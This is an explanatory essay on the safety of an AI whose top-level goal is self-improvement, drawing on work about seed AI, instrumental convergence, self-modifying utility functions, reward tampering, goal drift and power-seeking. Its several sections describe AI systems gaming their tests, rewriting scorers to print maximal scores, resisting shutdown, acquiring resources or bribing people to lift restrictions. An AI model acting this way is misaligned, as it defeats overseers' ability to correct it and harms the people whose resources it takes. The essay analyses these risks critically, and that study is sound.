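# Is it safe to build an AI whose top-level goal is to improve itself?

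## What would it mean to make self-improvement an AI's top-level goal?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or designs its successor, and the improved system then does the same again, better or faster. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, wrote that computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began. In most proposals, the improvement serves another goal, such as finding more drugs or writing better programs. In one design, however, the AI's highest goal is to become more capable, and it is free to change any part of itself, including its code.

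### Good's argument and the seed AI

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the sentence without this condition. Good also thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

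The idea was older than the paper. Good had already described the mechanism in a 1959 text, and Turing had remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". Both appear in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012).

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good's version skips. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it could design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Chalmers uses this to argue that AI somewhat more intelligent than people would lead to superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the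 cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He grants that the argument requires intelligence to be comparable across systems. He also qualifies it with the words "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, active prevention and disinclination.

I. J. Good's argument is about a machine's ability to design a machine better than itself. A machine with that ability might have no reason to use it, and a top-level goal of self-improvement is one way to give it a reason.

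An AI may also reach a point where it can no longer improve itself. J. S. Hall, who has written on the limits of self-improving programs, points out that a mind able to create its equal need not be able to improve itself without bound. Researchers now express part of this question as a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. The term "intelligence explosion" has also taken on a more practical meaning than Good's, a sharp AI-driven speed-up in AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

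Good imagined a machine that starts out above the human level and builds other machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined one that starts out less capable. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create new infrastructure rapidly (he was thinking of nanotechnology). *Seed AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, adds that the rewriting happens without human intervention and that the program might begin with minimal intelligence.

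For an AI, rewriting itself is similar to building a successor. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, observes that a program can crash if it alters the code it is running. In practice it would edit a copy and restart, or launch the new version on another computer and then decide which version to switch off. Either way there is an older version and a newer one, which is why the definition of recursive self-improvement covers both self-rewriting and building a successor.

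### Ends and means

By these definitions, a seed AI could be trying to achieve almost anything. A system's top-level goal is the goal that everything else it pursues is meant to serve. Older texts use the terms "supergoal", "final goal" or "terminal goal". A subgoal is something the system pursues only because it serves a higher goal. For example, someone might open a car door to get into the car, get into the car to drive to work, and drive to work to make money.

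That example comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI, which also shows how to calculate a subgoal's value. Suppose an outcome A has a desirability of 14.81, and an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A. Then E has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If A's desirability later falls to 10.06, E's falls to about 8.35. If A becomes worthless, so does E, because a subgoal has no value of its own. Yudkowsky thinks that a system with enough computing power could do without subgoals and score every possible action directly by its predicted effect on the top-level goal.

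In Yudkowsky's design, the only top-level goal is "Friendliness", meaning roughly the behaviour that people would call friendly: benefiting humans and not harming them. Self-improvement is a subgoal. The AI values it because it predicts that improving itself will lead to a more effective future AI, which will lead to more Friendliness if it is still Friendly. The AI would therefore see no value in a rewrite that made it far more effective but removed its Friendliness. Yudkowsky says that Friendliness does not overrule the other goals in such a system, because they get their desirability from it. A plan that does not lead to Friendliness never looks attractive to the AI.

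Yudkowsky also considers the reverse arrangement, in which self-improvement is an independent top-level goal that outranks Friendliness. Programmers might choose this to make a young AI spend most of its effort on long-term self-improvement instead of on being useful to the few people within reach. He calls this an incorrect "hack". The programmers want the AI to improve because a more powerful Friendly AI would benefit humanity, and he thinks the AI's goals should contain that reason as well as the conclusion that it should improve itself.

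Giving an AI self-improvement as its top-level goal means adopting this hack on purpose. The AI might still help people, earn money or prove theorems, but only to the extent that doing so made it more capable. Turchin describes an "optimization trap", in which a system finds its own improvement so promising that it never returns to the problem it was supposed to solve. An AI whose top-level goal is self-improvement would have no other problem to return to.

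Self-improvement turns up as a subgoal of almost any top-level goal. Yudkowsky lists self-enhancement among the "convergent subgoals", which arise under many different top-level goals without anyone designing them in. The general thesis, now called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. There are exceptions. Yudkowsky's example is a mind whose top-level goal is to terminate itself, which will not normally adopt survival as a subgoal. If the thesis is roughly right, an observer can learn little about an AI's top-level goal by watching it improve itself, since an AI built to cure cancer might do much the same for a while.

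According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any top-level goal, so an AI's intelligence would not determine its goal either. Turchin would qualify this slightly. He argues that an AI will develop the particular abilities its goal requires, so one devoted to making paper clips would have little use for skill at poetry unless it helped make paper clips.

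### What may change, who approves, and what for

People who talk about "self-improving AI" often treat three separate questions as one: what the system may change, who approves a change, and what the change is for.

Turchin divides what a self-improving AI could change into four levels. The lowest is hardware, which can be improved with faster processors, more of them, or specialised chips. The second is learning, which means acquiring knowledge without large structural changes. People usually leave learning out when they talk about self-improvement, although Turchin notes that in a neural network it is similar to changing the program. The third is code. Changes here range from routine optimisation, where a compiler improves its own code by around 20% and then levels off, to writing new modules, to rewriting the core of the system or replacing what Turchin calls its master algorithm, the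 main principle by which it thinks. The highest level is the goal system. Subgoals change all the time because they are just the current plan. The interpretation of the final goal can change while its wording stays the same, and the final goal itself can also change. Turchin counts about thirty kinds of improvement in all, including sublevels and side routes such as acquiring money or running more copies of itself.

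Current systems are in the middle of this ladder. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides today's agents into a model, whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the parameters. In recent experiments, a self-rewriting agent is one that edits the program, prompts or tools around its language model, and sometimes the editing procedure as well.

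Lower-level changes to an AI can also alter its final goal by accident. Turchin thinks an AI would probably not change its final goal intentionally, but that the goal could shift when it has to be encoded again in a new architecture. Goal drift means any change in what a system pursues over successive rewrites, intended or not.

Who approves a proposed change depends on the gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects it. A gate can be a test suite, a human reviewer or a proof checker, and it can be strict even when the system has great freedom to propose changes. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could generate and modify its own problem-solving rules, but its user acted as the gate. Ren and colleagues, following an earlier critique, point out that the program depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules.

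Any gate also needs a measure of improvement, a standard for judging whether one version of a system is better than another. That standard is hard to define when self-improvement is itself the top-level goal. Under Turchin's definitions, an agent improves when it gets better at consistently reaching some goal R, self-improves when it changes itself to do so, and self-improves recursively when earlier gains contribute to later ones. R has to come from outside these definitions. If R is "become more capable", the definition of improvement is circular until someone specifies what the system should be capable of and how to measure it.

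The purpose of a change to an AI depends on the AI's top-level goal, not on who approves the change. An AI could approve all of its own changes and still be working towards a goal that people gave it, and a committee could review every change to an AI whose only goal is to improve itself.

An unrestricted self-improver is the most extreme case. It may change any part of itself, including its tests, and no other goal or rule limits how. Taken literally, this means it may even change its goal of self-improvement.

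### Four cases

Four kinds of system, which the phrase "self-improving AI" can easily cover, come apart once these questions get separate answers.

| Case | What may change | Who approves | What the change is for | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers use AI to write code | Whatever the engineers hand over, including code for the next model | The engineers | The developer's purposes | Routine |
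| An agent edits its own program under a fixed test | Program, prompts and tools, but not the test | The test | A better score on tasks that people chose | Exists, mostly in research |
| A system designs its successor for a human-set purpose | The successor's code, training and parameters | People, or gates that people set up | The purpose that people set | Exists in part, under supervision |
| An unrestricted self-improver | Everything, including goal and tests | The system itself | Its own improvement | No known example |

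AI-assisted engineering is not new. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Agents that edit themselves are newer. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025. Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents in general as moving from prototypes into deployment.

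Successor design is the case that is changing fastest and whose terms cause the most confusion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. That is a real share of the work of making Claude's successor, but people still choose what the successor is for. Fortune reports that some leading companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Both definitions concern how much of the work the AI does and how closely people oversee it, not its top-level goal. A company that says it is close to recursive self-improvement is therefore not necessarily saying that its AI seeks its own improvement as an end.

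No leading developer says that it is building an AI whose top-level goal is to improve itself. The goal would be easy to write down. Turchin lists several circumstances in which an AI might begin improving itself, including one in which owners he describes as reckless simply tell it, "you must become a superintelligence". If an owner gave that instruction to one of today's self-rewriting agents, people would still control the test, the underlying model and the computers. The agent would be unrestricted only if the owner gave up control of those too.

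## What counts as an improvement, and could the AI change the standard?

Suppose a rewrite makes an AI better at proving theorems and worse at translating French. Whether the AI has improved depends on how much each skill counts, which the instruction "improve yourself" does not specify. Turchin quotes Yampolskiy's view that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always means a loss in another. "Always" is probably too strong, but most changes to a complex system involve some trade-off, so the measure of improvement will often decide which of two rewrites counts as better. The AI has no reason to keep an ability the measure leaves out, unless that ability helps it score higher.

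### Four candidate measures

The simplest measure is a score on a fixed test suite. It rewards any change that raises the score, including memorising the answers and giving up abilities the suite doesn't test. Some self-rewriting agents have already gamed their tests in experiments.

Even a score the AI hasn't tampered with can be misleading. Turchin compares an AI that solves ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100 with one that solves nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails the tenth badly. Their averages are almost equal (100 and 99), but he would let only the first drive a car. Small gains also take many trials to confirm. He cites a chess programmer's estimate that showing one chess program to be 1% better than another takes more than 10,000 games, with a result of perhaps 5,050 wins to 4,950 losses. But if no games were drawn, two equally good programs would give the newer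 one a lead at least that large about one time in six, and it would take about 40,000 games to put the same percentage lead two standard deviations above chance. An AI that adopts thousands of small rewrites has to test each one this extensively or accept some that only look like improvements.

A fixed test suite also stops being useful once the AI solves every task in it. Turchin suggests having the AI compete against a copy of itself, which is how the game-playing program AlphaZero learned. But he warns that a contest between powerful copies might spread into the outside world.

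Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a more basic reason not to define intelligence by a list of tests. If a sequence of digits counted as random whenever it passed a particular set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Their own measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, within one limit on reward:

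Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

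The weights make simple environments count for much more than complex ones. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An extra 0.4 of expected reward adds 0.05 to the score in the simpler environment and about 0.0004 in the more complex one. Legg and Hutter point out that, by this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. That result is reasonable for a definition of general intelligence, but an AI with this measure as its top-level goal could give up skill at medicine for small gains at very simple games. The score also doesn't depend on what the rewards are for, so an environment that rewards the agent for deceiving people counts as much as an equally simple one that rewards it for helping them.

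Nobody can calculate this score, because K is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical version has to sample a finite number of environments, which brings back most of the problems of a test suite. The weights also depend on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits, which they say is small for reasonable machines. But a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

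Another candidate is the ability to produce further improvements, which Turchin calls meta-improvement. This seems to suit recursive self-improvement, but if version 1 is good because it leads to a better version 2, someone still has to say what makes version 2 better. If the answer is always that it leads to a better next version, the AI never has to do anything except produce new versions. If the AI is instead scored on its gain from one version to the next, it can benefit from damaging itself first. By dropping from 60 to 40 and then climbing to 70, it can claim a 30-point improvement, whereas going directly from 60 to 70 would have earned it 10.

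The amount of compute an AI controls is much easier to count. An AI that measured its improvement this way would benefit from buying, renting or stealing processors, and would gain nothing from an algorithm that did the same work on half as many. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives an extreme example of instrumental convergence, an agent that only calculates digits of π but still has reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. Those resources are a means to the agent's goal, whereas acquiring compute would be the goal itself for an AI that measured improvement by it.

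Designers could combine several measures, but they would have to choose the weights. Turchin would replace the single number with an AI's probability of success on each possible task. This describes the AI more accurately, but it no longer determines which of two versions is better when each outperforms the other on some tasks.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

An unrestricted self-improver could also edit the measure. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what an agent would do if it could change its own utility function, the formula that gives each course of events a number for how good it is. In a self-improver, this formula would be the measure of improvement. They define three kinds of agent:

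- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, whatever rewrites it makes.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts that the rewritten version will choose the later actions.

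Suppose an AI's utility function is a built-in scorer that counts how many of 100 tasks the AI solves. The AI currently solves 60 and can rewrite itself in one of two ways. One is an upgrade that would let it solve 70. The other is a hack that would replace the scorer with a line of code that always prints 100, though the AI would still solve only 60 tasks.

| Agent | Value of the upgrade | Value of the hack | Choice |
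|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 or 70 | 100 | The hack |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either, or neither |
| Realistic | 70 | At most 60 | The upgrade |

The hedonistic agent uses the new scorer to judge what happens after the hack, so it expects a score of 100. It values the upgrade at 60 under the paper's exact definition, and at 70 in a variant where it foresees its own later actions, so it prefers the hack in both cases. The ignorant agent expects to keep solving 60 tasks whatever it does, so it has no preference. The realistic agent foresees that after the hack it would score 100 without solving anything, and would have no reason to try. That future is worth between 0 and 60 by its present scorer.

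Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is always optimal. In their model, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the value of each later step. The constant function is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can get. If γ is 0.9, this is 10, while a steady score of 70 out of 100 is worth 7. In the worst case, the agent then tries only to survive and keep receiving its meaningless score, and people may find it hard to stop the agent.

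The ignorant agent gives every rewrite the same value, so it might adopt one that ruins it. By contrast, if the realistic agent starts out choosing actions optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would act worse after even one of them lowers the agent's expected utility now. An optimal agent therefore never picks that successor, and the same reasoning applies to each later version.

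This theorem is about keeping a goal and has little bearing on getting better at achieving one. An agent that already acts optimally can improve only details such as how fast it runs. The theorem does not cover the realistic agent in the example above, which started at 60 and could do better. That agent prefers the upgrade because of how it calculates value.

The proof also assumes that utility depends only on what happens in the world, not on the agent's record of modifications. A scorer that counts solved tasks meets this condition, but a scorer that rates the design of the AI's code does not, and neither does the goal of adopting as many improvements as possible. So the theorem does not apply to an AI that values self-improvement purely for its own sake.

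### Does rationality protect the measure?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues formalised this argument and found that it holds only for an agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its current goal.

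*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further and argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all, because an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic says that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and must keep it to achieve it. Southan answers that she may reasonably treat the unpainted wall as irrelevant to a future in which she no longer has the goal. He also grants that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons.

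Another participant in that discussion traces the disagreement to what the agent maximises. If the agent adds up future value as judged by its original goal, it will protect that goal. If it judges each moment by whatever goal it has at the time, it will want goals that are easy to satisfy. These are roughly the realistic and hedonistic agents described earlier. An AI's intelligence does not determine which kind it is, so its designers cannot rely on intelligence alone to preserve the standard.

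### Tampering with the input

A realistic agent can still cheat if the measure gets its score from somewhere else. In the example, the scorer was the AI's utility function. Suppose instead that it is a separate program, and the AI's utility is whatever number that program prints. The hack now changes only the information that reaches the utility function. A printed 100 is better than a printed 70 by the AI's present utility function, so a realistic agent picks the hack. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their theorem does not rule this out, and give the example of an AI that keeps its goal of winning at chess but alters the chess program to report high rewards.

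In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate the problem of an AI changing its reward function from the problem of it changing the function's input. They think design principles can remove the incentive for both, under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function depends only on the state of the world, not on what later reward functions will be. An AI whose goal includes improving its own reward function breaks this assumption.

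Their main example is a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. It is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which tries to maximise the reward it receives, sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles, and keeps gathering rocks.

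A third agent, much like the ignorant agent, plans as if its present reward function will control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function, and the agent then gathers diamonds. Its indifference to being changed would be dangerous if a rewrite could damage it, but here that indifference lets people fix a mistake. A realistic self-improver would protect everything in its first test suite, including the mistakes.

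### Goal drift

Everitt's realistic agent keeps its goal because it never makes a mistake. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines slightly imperfect agents. If the agent always picks the best action by its own standards but has a slightly wrong utility function or view of the world, the possible loss does not grow as it rewrites itself. If it sometimes picks a slightly worse action, the loss can grow exponentially.

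The cause is discounting: a disaster many steps ahead counts for little today, so an agent that overlooks small losses may adopt a rewrite that leads to disaster. If it overlooks losses of up to ε in present value, the worst-case loss after t steps is ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss can reach the maximum of 10 after 67 steps. An error of 0.01 in the utility function would cause a loss of at most 0.2, however long the agent ran. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent along the way.

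This goal drift is accidental, but an AI could also change its goal on purpose. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) expects advanced AI systems to revise their goals as they learn, and looks for ways to keep the changes small or gradual. He does not think the problem has a full solution that is both general and realistic.

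An earlier analysis of his starts with a goal, G, that includes its own improvement. Under G, the AI has to achieve some good end, create an improved goal G1 that keeps to the spirit of G, and fulfil G1. G1 contains the same instructions, so it leads to G2, and so on. Each goal has to add something to the last, and small errors could build up until the result is nothing like G.

He asks whether the series settles down, so that each goal is almost the same as the next. Its endpoint would be an infinite goal that contains itself, which standard set theory does not allow but a variant does. He sketches a way to measure the distance between such goals by turning each one into a family of fractal shapes, and finds it plausible that the series converges. He compares it to drawing a Koch snowflake, which is made by adding smaller and smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. The first few drawings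 look quite different, but the hundredth is almost the same as the one before it.

He therefore concludes that a very powerful mind that has already been through many rounds of self-improvement may keep its goals roughly constant in spirit. But an AI with human-like goals would probably be near the start of that process, and he knows of no reason to believe that its goals won't drift radically. Even if he is right, the AI's goals could become stable only after they had moved a long way from people's.

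The reassuring half also depends on assumptions that he does not prove. A series may never settle down even if its steps keep getting smaller. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. His distance compares the structure of goals, so it might treat two goals as close even if they would affect people very differently, such as a goal and the same goal with the word "not" inserted. Each goal also contains its own interpretation of what keeping to its spirit means, and that interpretation can drift too.

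Goertzel's 2024 proposal gives the AI an additional goal of keeping each change to its goals to at most c times the size of the previous one, where c is a fixed number less than 1. If the first change has size 1, all the changes together can never exceed 10 when c is 0.9, or 2 when c is 0.5. This limit is proportional to the first change, which might itself be large. Goertzel lists seven ways the scheme could fail, including random disturbances, rare extreme events and a distance measure that ignores something important.

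He also considers letting the AI edit the distance measure. He introduces a fixed "super-metric", which the AI does not use, to argue that the AI's goals would still settle down. The argument works only if changes that are small by the AI's own measure are also small by the super-metric, and nothing in the AI's design guarantees this.

### Locking the measure

Designers could put the standard for improvement where the AI cannot edit it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in a formal design based on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The design receives its utility function from outside as read-only data. Goertzel doubts that this kind of restriction would hold in an advanced AI. He expects the parts that can change to get around the parts that cannot, and thinks the AI might persuade or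 bribe someone to remove the restriction. If the restriction does hold, the AI is no longer unrestricted, because it cannot change what counts as an improvement.

If nothing prevents the AI from changing its standard for improvement, the goal has no fixed content. "Become more capable" means whatever the current version counts as more capable, and the next version may count something else. People who approved the goal at the start would have approved its wording without knowing what later versions would take it to mean.

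A realistic agent does not avoid this dilemma. It is free to edit its measure but chooses not to, because it judges every rewrite by the measure its designers first gave it. Its top-level goal is to do well by that measure, and it improves itself only as a means to that end.

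## Why do critics expect such an AI to harm people?

The usual argument that an AI built to improve itself would harm people does not assume that it would dislike them. It assumes that the AI would need things that people own or control. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI seeks more capability as an end.
2. Compute, energy, money and freedom from interruption raise its capability at almost every level it might reach.
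3. Nothing in its goal counts against taking these things from people.
4. The AI becomes able to take them.

The conclusion is that it will probably take them.

Most of this reasoning comes from two works about AI in general. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", which Omohundro defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea as one of two theses about the goals of intelligent agents.

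### Two theses about goals

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, acquiring resources, using them efficiently, and self-improvement.

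Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

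His other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals are likely or how hard it would be to give an AI a particular one. Critics use it to argue against the hope that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that endless self-improvement is pointless.

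### Would the AI really seek capability as an end?

The first premise looks true by definition, since it just describes the design. But the best-known defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, doesn't strictly cover this design. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as self-improvement, because an agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long. An agent that wants to be more efficient doesn't have that problem, so the exclusion probably weakens the premise only slightly.

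A more serious difficulty is that developers mostly train AI systems instead of writing goals into their code, and a trained system may not have the goal its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct, without making them more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A system trained to make itself more capable could similarly end up seeking high benchmark scores or the approval of whoever reviews its upgrades.

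If that happened, the first premise would be false and the argument would not apply as it stands. Critics could still appeal to instrumental convergence, because a system with some other goal might also seek resources and freedom from interruption. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for example, treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. But this second argument is weaker, because critics would have to predict the behaviour of an agent whose goal nobody knows.

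The best-known attempt to make that prediction rigorous is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If the agent ranks all ten outcomes at random, there is a nine in ten chance that its favourite requires staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the same reasoning would also predict that most agents choose a harmless state, if that state were large enough. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 90 states, about 91% of agents would be predicted to go there. Either the danger is easy to fix, or the number of states is weak evidence of what a real agent will want.

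Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but finds a related limit. An agent that considers most outcomes good will want the power to avoid the few bad ones, while one that considers most outcomes bad will want the power to bring about the few good ones. These aims can require different choices, so we can't always tell which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goal.

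These objections are much weaker for an AI whose top-level goal really is self-improvement. Because its goal is known, we can tell without averaging over random goals that permanent shutdown would end its progress.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether seven present-day language models would seek power while doing routine jobs on a Linux computer. Power-seeking meant trying to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the jobs needed. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. The corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% by model, and some of the behaviour behind the highest rate looked more like confusion than strategy. As a check, the researchers instead explicitly told one model to acquire extra privileges and to persist despite termination signals, and the judge found power-seeking in all 40 of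 those runs.

The low rates are evidence against the idea that current models seek power whatever they are asked to do, although Azarm and colleagues say their tasks may have been too short for power-seeking to emerge. The check suggests that telling a model to seek power can strongly affect what it does, at least for one model in a sandbox. It doesn't show that the model adopted power as a top-level goal or would have hurt anyone to get power.

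The training objection makes the four-premise argument a less certain prediction about any real system. It doesn't make building the system much safer, because developers who tried to build a self-improver and got something else might not know what they had built.

### Why a top-level goal is worse than a subgoal

Almost any goal-seeking AI might try to improve itself, so critics need to explain why it matters whether improvement is the top-level goal. One reason is that an AI improving itself to do a job usually reaches a point where it should stop improving itself and do the job.

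Suppose an AI has a task that would take 1,000 hours at its current speed, and its goal is to finish as soon as possible. Each upgrade takes 40 hours to design and install, and doubles the AI's speed.

| Upgrades | Hours spent upgrading | Hours spent on the task | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 40 | 500 | 540 |
| 2 | 80 | 250 | 330 |
| 3 | 120 | 125 | 245 |
| 4 | 160 | 62.5 | 222.5 |
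| 5 | 200 | 31.25 | 231.25 |

The fourth upgrade is worthwhile because it takes 40 hours and saves 62.5. The fifth would also take 40 hours but save only 31.25, so the AI should stop at four. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent may prefer less intelligence if the drawbacks of having more outweigh the benefits. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

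Now suppose the AI's top-level goal is to be faster. The fifth upgrade would double its speed again, and so would the sixth. The 40 hours matter to this AI only if it could have used them for a better upgrade. Shrinking gains would not make it stop either. If each gain were half the last, taking its speed from 100 to 150, then 175, then 187.5, it would never pass 200, but each upgrade would still make it faster. It would stop only if no further gain was possible or the next upgrade was too likely to damage it. In both cases, it would have a reason to look for a way around the obstacle.

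For an AI to stop, its task has to be limited, and its goal also has to penalize using time or resources. The AI in the example stops because its goal penalizes delay. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips, with no relevant penalty for using extra resources. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, because each check makes it slightly more certain that there are 32.

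The other reason is that such an AI would ignore the side effects of its upgrades on people. Suppose an upgrade requires taking over a hospital's computers. An AI whose top-level goal is to cure patients expects the upgrade to lead to 1,000 extra cures, but expects the loss of the computers to prevent 1,500. It rejects the upgrade because it values improvement only as a way to cure people. An AI that values improvement for its own sake doesn't count the 1,500 patients when it decides.

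If the hospital would lose only 500 cures, the medical AI would take the computers too. A higher goal protects people only as far as it includes their interests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines an AI whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives every living person tumours to run more trials. That AI would be catastrophic even though self-improvement would be only a subgoal for it. A top-level goal of self-improvement removes even the partial protection that a useful higher goal would give.

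### Do more resources always help?

An AI whose only goal is to become more capable could keep acquiring resources after a company would stop, even though extra resources usually help less and less. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the AI's capability score. Going from 1,000 processors to 10,000 adds 10 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only another 10. A company would stop buying processors when the next one cost more than it would earn. The AI isn't trying to make a profit, so it would have reason to stop only if the same effort would increase its capability more in some other way.

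Diminishing returns from extra hardware might lead the AI to switch from buying processors to writing better algorithms. But they don't create a point at which the AI has enough compute. Each further gain also takes more hardware than the last, which could increase the total that the AI wants.

Bostrom adds that resources may also become easier to get. If an AI could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch could let it gradually collect resources across space. Continuing to expand could then be worthwhile even with steeply declining returns. He accepts that spending resources to get more of them might not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or competes with others of similar power.

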